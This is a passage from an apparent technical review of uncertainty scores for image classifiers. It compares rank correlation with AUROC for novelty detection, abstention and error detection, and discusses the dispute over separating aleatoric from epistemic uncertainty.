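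The real breakdown could be different, and MC dropout may also do better than entropy on the dissimilar classes. Ji and colleagues do not publish the two AUROCs separately. Separate AUROCs would be more useful than the correlation to someone designing a system that abstains, and they can be calculated from just the scores and labels already used in the check.

The Gaussian process is a more extreme case, ranking third by correlation, at 0.390, but with a detection AUROC of only 0.575. The two measures can differ this much because the correlation uses no familiar images, so it doesn't measure whether novel images have higher scores than familiar ones. A score could be lower for every CIFAR-100 image than for any CIFAR-10 image and still put the CIFAR-100 classes in perfect order, which would give a correlation of 0.79 and a detection AUROC of zero. Conversely, a score that was higher for every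 novel image than for any familiar one, but did not depend on the novel image's class, could have a detection AUROC of 1 and a correlation near zero.

The check has uses that a detection test lacks. A clearly negative result, like that of the residual flow, is a warning that a score depends on something other than resemblance to the training classes. A positive result suggests that the network's features place related classes near one another, which could help someone choose which unfamiliar images to label next. If the aim is to add subjects that the training set lacks entirely, it would make sense to label bottles before leopards.

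### Correlation with human disagreement and with the size of errors

Researchers also correlate uncertainty scores with quantities other than novelty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) uses disagreement between people. Several annotators label each ImageNet photograph, and the entropy of their labels measures how ambiguous the photograph is. A good score should be high where people disagree. The benchmark covers eighteen methods on ImageNet, each on a ResNet-50 with five random seeds. Some methods produce many predictions per image, and for these the benchmark tries up to fourteen ways of reducing the predictions to one number.

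Almost all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with human disagreement, but Mahalanobis distance had none. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this a strength, because a measure of novelty should not rise merely because a familiar scene is ambiguous. That makes sense for novelty detection but is a weakness for abstention, since people disagree most about the images that a classifier is likely to get wrong, and in the same benchmark Mahalanobis distance could not separate wrong labels from correct ones on ordinary images.

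MC dropout's novelty correlation of 0.433 lies inside this range but is not comparable with it. The novelty correlation measures agreement with a label on a hundred classes, while the range measures agreement with the opinions of annotators on tens of thousands of photographs. Their ceilings also differ. Annotators agree completely on many photographs, which all tie at zero entropy. For large samples, the highest possible rank correlation is the square root of 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares of each tied group. If annotators agreed on 80% of images and all the rest had different entropies, the ceiling would be √(1 − 0.8³), or 0.70. At 50% it would be 0.94. The same formula gives 0.79 for tied groups of 30% and 70%, as in the novelty check. Mucsányi and colleagues note that ties keep the maximum below 1 but do not know its value, so it is hard to tell how much the correlations could still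 improve.

In tasks that predict a quantity, researchers can correlate uncertainty with the size of the error. Mi and colleagues did this for image sharpening and depth estimation, at the level of single pixels, small blocks, larger patches and whole images. The correlation can differ between these levels, because a score may identify the harder images but locate the errors within them poorly. The correlation was high when they applied dropout at layers where it did little damage to the output. An image classifier's prediction is usually scored only as right or wrong, so the corresponding measure is AUROC for detecting wrong labels, which doesn't require judging how similar the classes are.

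No single measure seems able to replace the others. Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods across many tasks and found that results on most tasks were moderately correlated, but the ability to detect altered images had little relation to the rest. Rankings also changed with the dataset. On nine of thirteen tasks, the order of the methods on CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of 0.5 or less with their order on ImageNet. MC dropout's second place in the novelty check may therefore not hold on larger photographs.

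### When two scores correlate with each other

A correlation between two uncertainty scores can also seem to show that they measure the same thing. Mucsányi and colleagues reasoned this way about the average entropy of the passes and mutual information, the usual measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They computed both for MC dropout, deep ensembles and ten other methods. The rank correlation between the two measures was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not work in practice.

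de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject the inference, in a revised version of a paper from 2024. If ambiguous images are also the ones a network knows least about, then the two kinds of uncertainty are correlated in reality, and accurate measures of them must be correlated too. A high correlation between the measures is therefore not proof of failure. For the same reason, a low correlation is not proof of success, since random numbers are uncorrelated with everything.

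The objection is right in principle, but it does not fully explain the figures. Mucsányi and colleagues had already expected some unavoidable correlation, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and a network therefore learns less about them. They estimated this part at no more than 0.45, far below 0.78. Their estimate is not conclusive, because it relies on the networks' measure of epistemic uncertainty. But de Jong and colleagues also go further than their theorem allows when they describe a high correlation on ImageNet as the sign of a well-calibrated model, because the theorem shows that good measures can be correlated, and bad ones can be too.

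Two scores can also be highly correlated overall but differ in how well they detect errors, which matters for abstention. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 10 wrong. Two scores put the 990 correct predictions in the same order, but one ranks the 10 errors as the least reliable and the other ranks them as the most reliable. The rank correlation between the scores is 0.94, yet the first has an AUROC of 1 for detecting errors and the second has an AUROC of 0. The correlation mostly reflects the correctly labelled images because there are so many of them, but a score's usefulness for abstention depends on where it ranks the few errors.

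De Jong and colleagues propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time and observing which measure responds. They varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100% of the dataset, and varied the ambiguity by shuffling the labels of a growing share of training images. On CIFAR-10, mutual information fell as the training set grew, including for MC dropout, as a measure of uncertainty from limited training data should. The average entropy should have stayed constant, but it changed too. This supports part of the criticism by Mucsányi and colleagues, with evidence that does not depend on how the two sources of uncertainty happen to coincide in a dataset.

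The same approach could make the novelty check more convincing. A researcher could train one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-10 with leopards as an eleventh class, then compare the scores for new photographs of leopards and bottles. If a score measures novelty, it should be lower for leopards in the second network and about the same for bottles, which neither network was trained on. The photographs would be the same in both tests, so their backgrounds and textures could not explain the difference.
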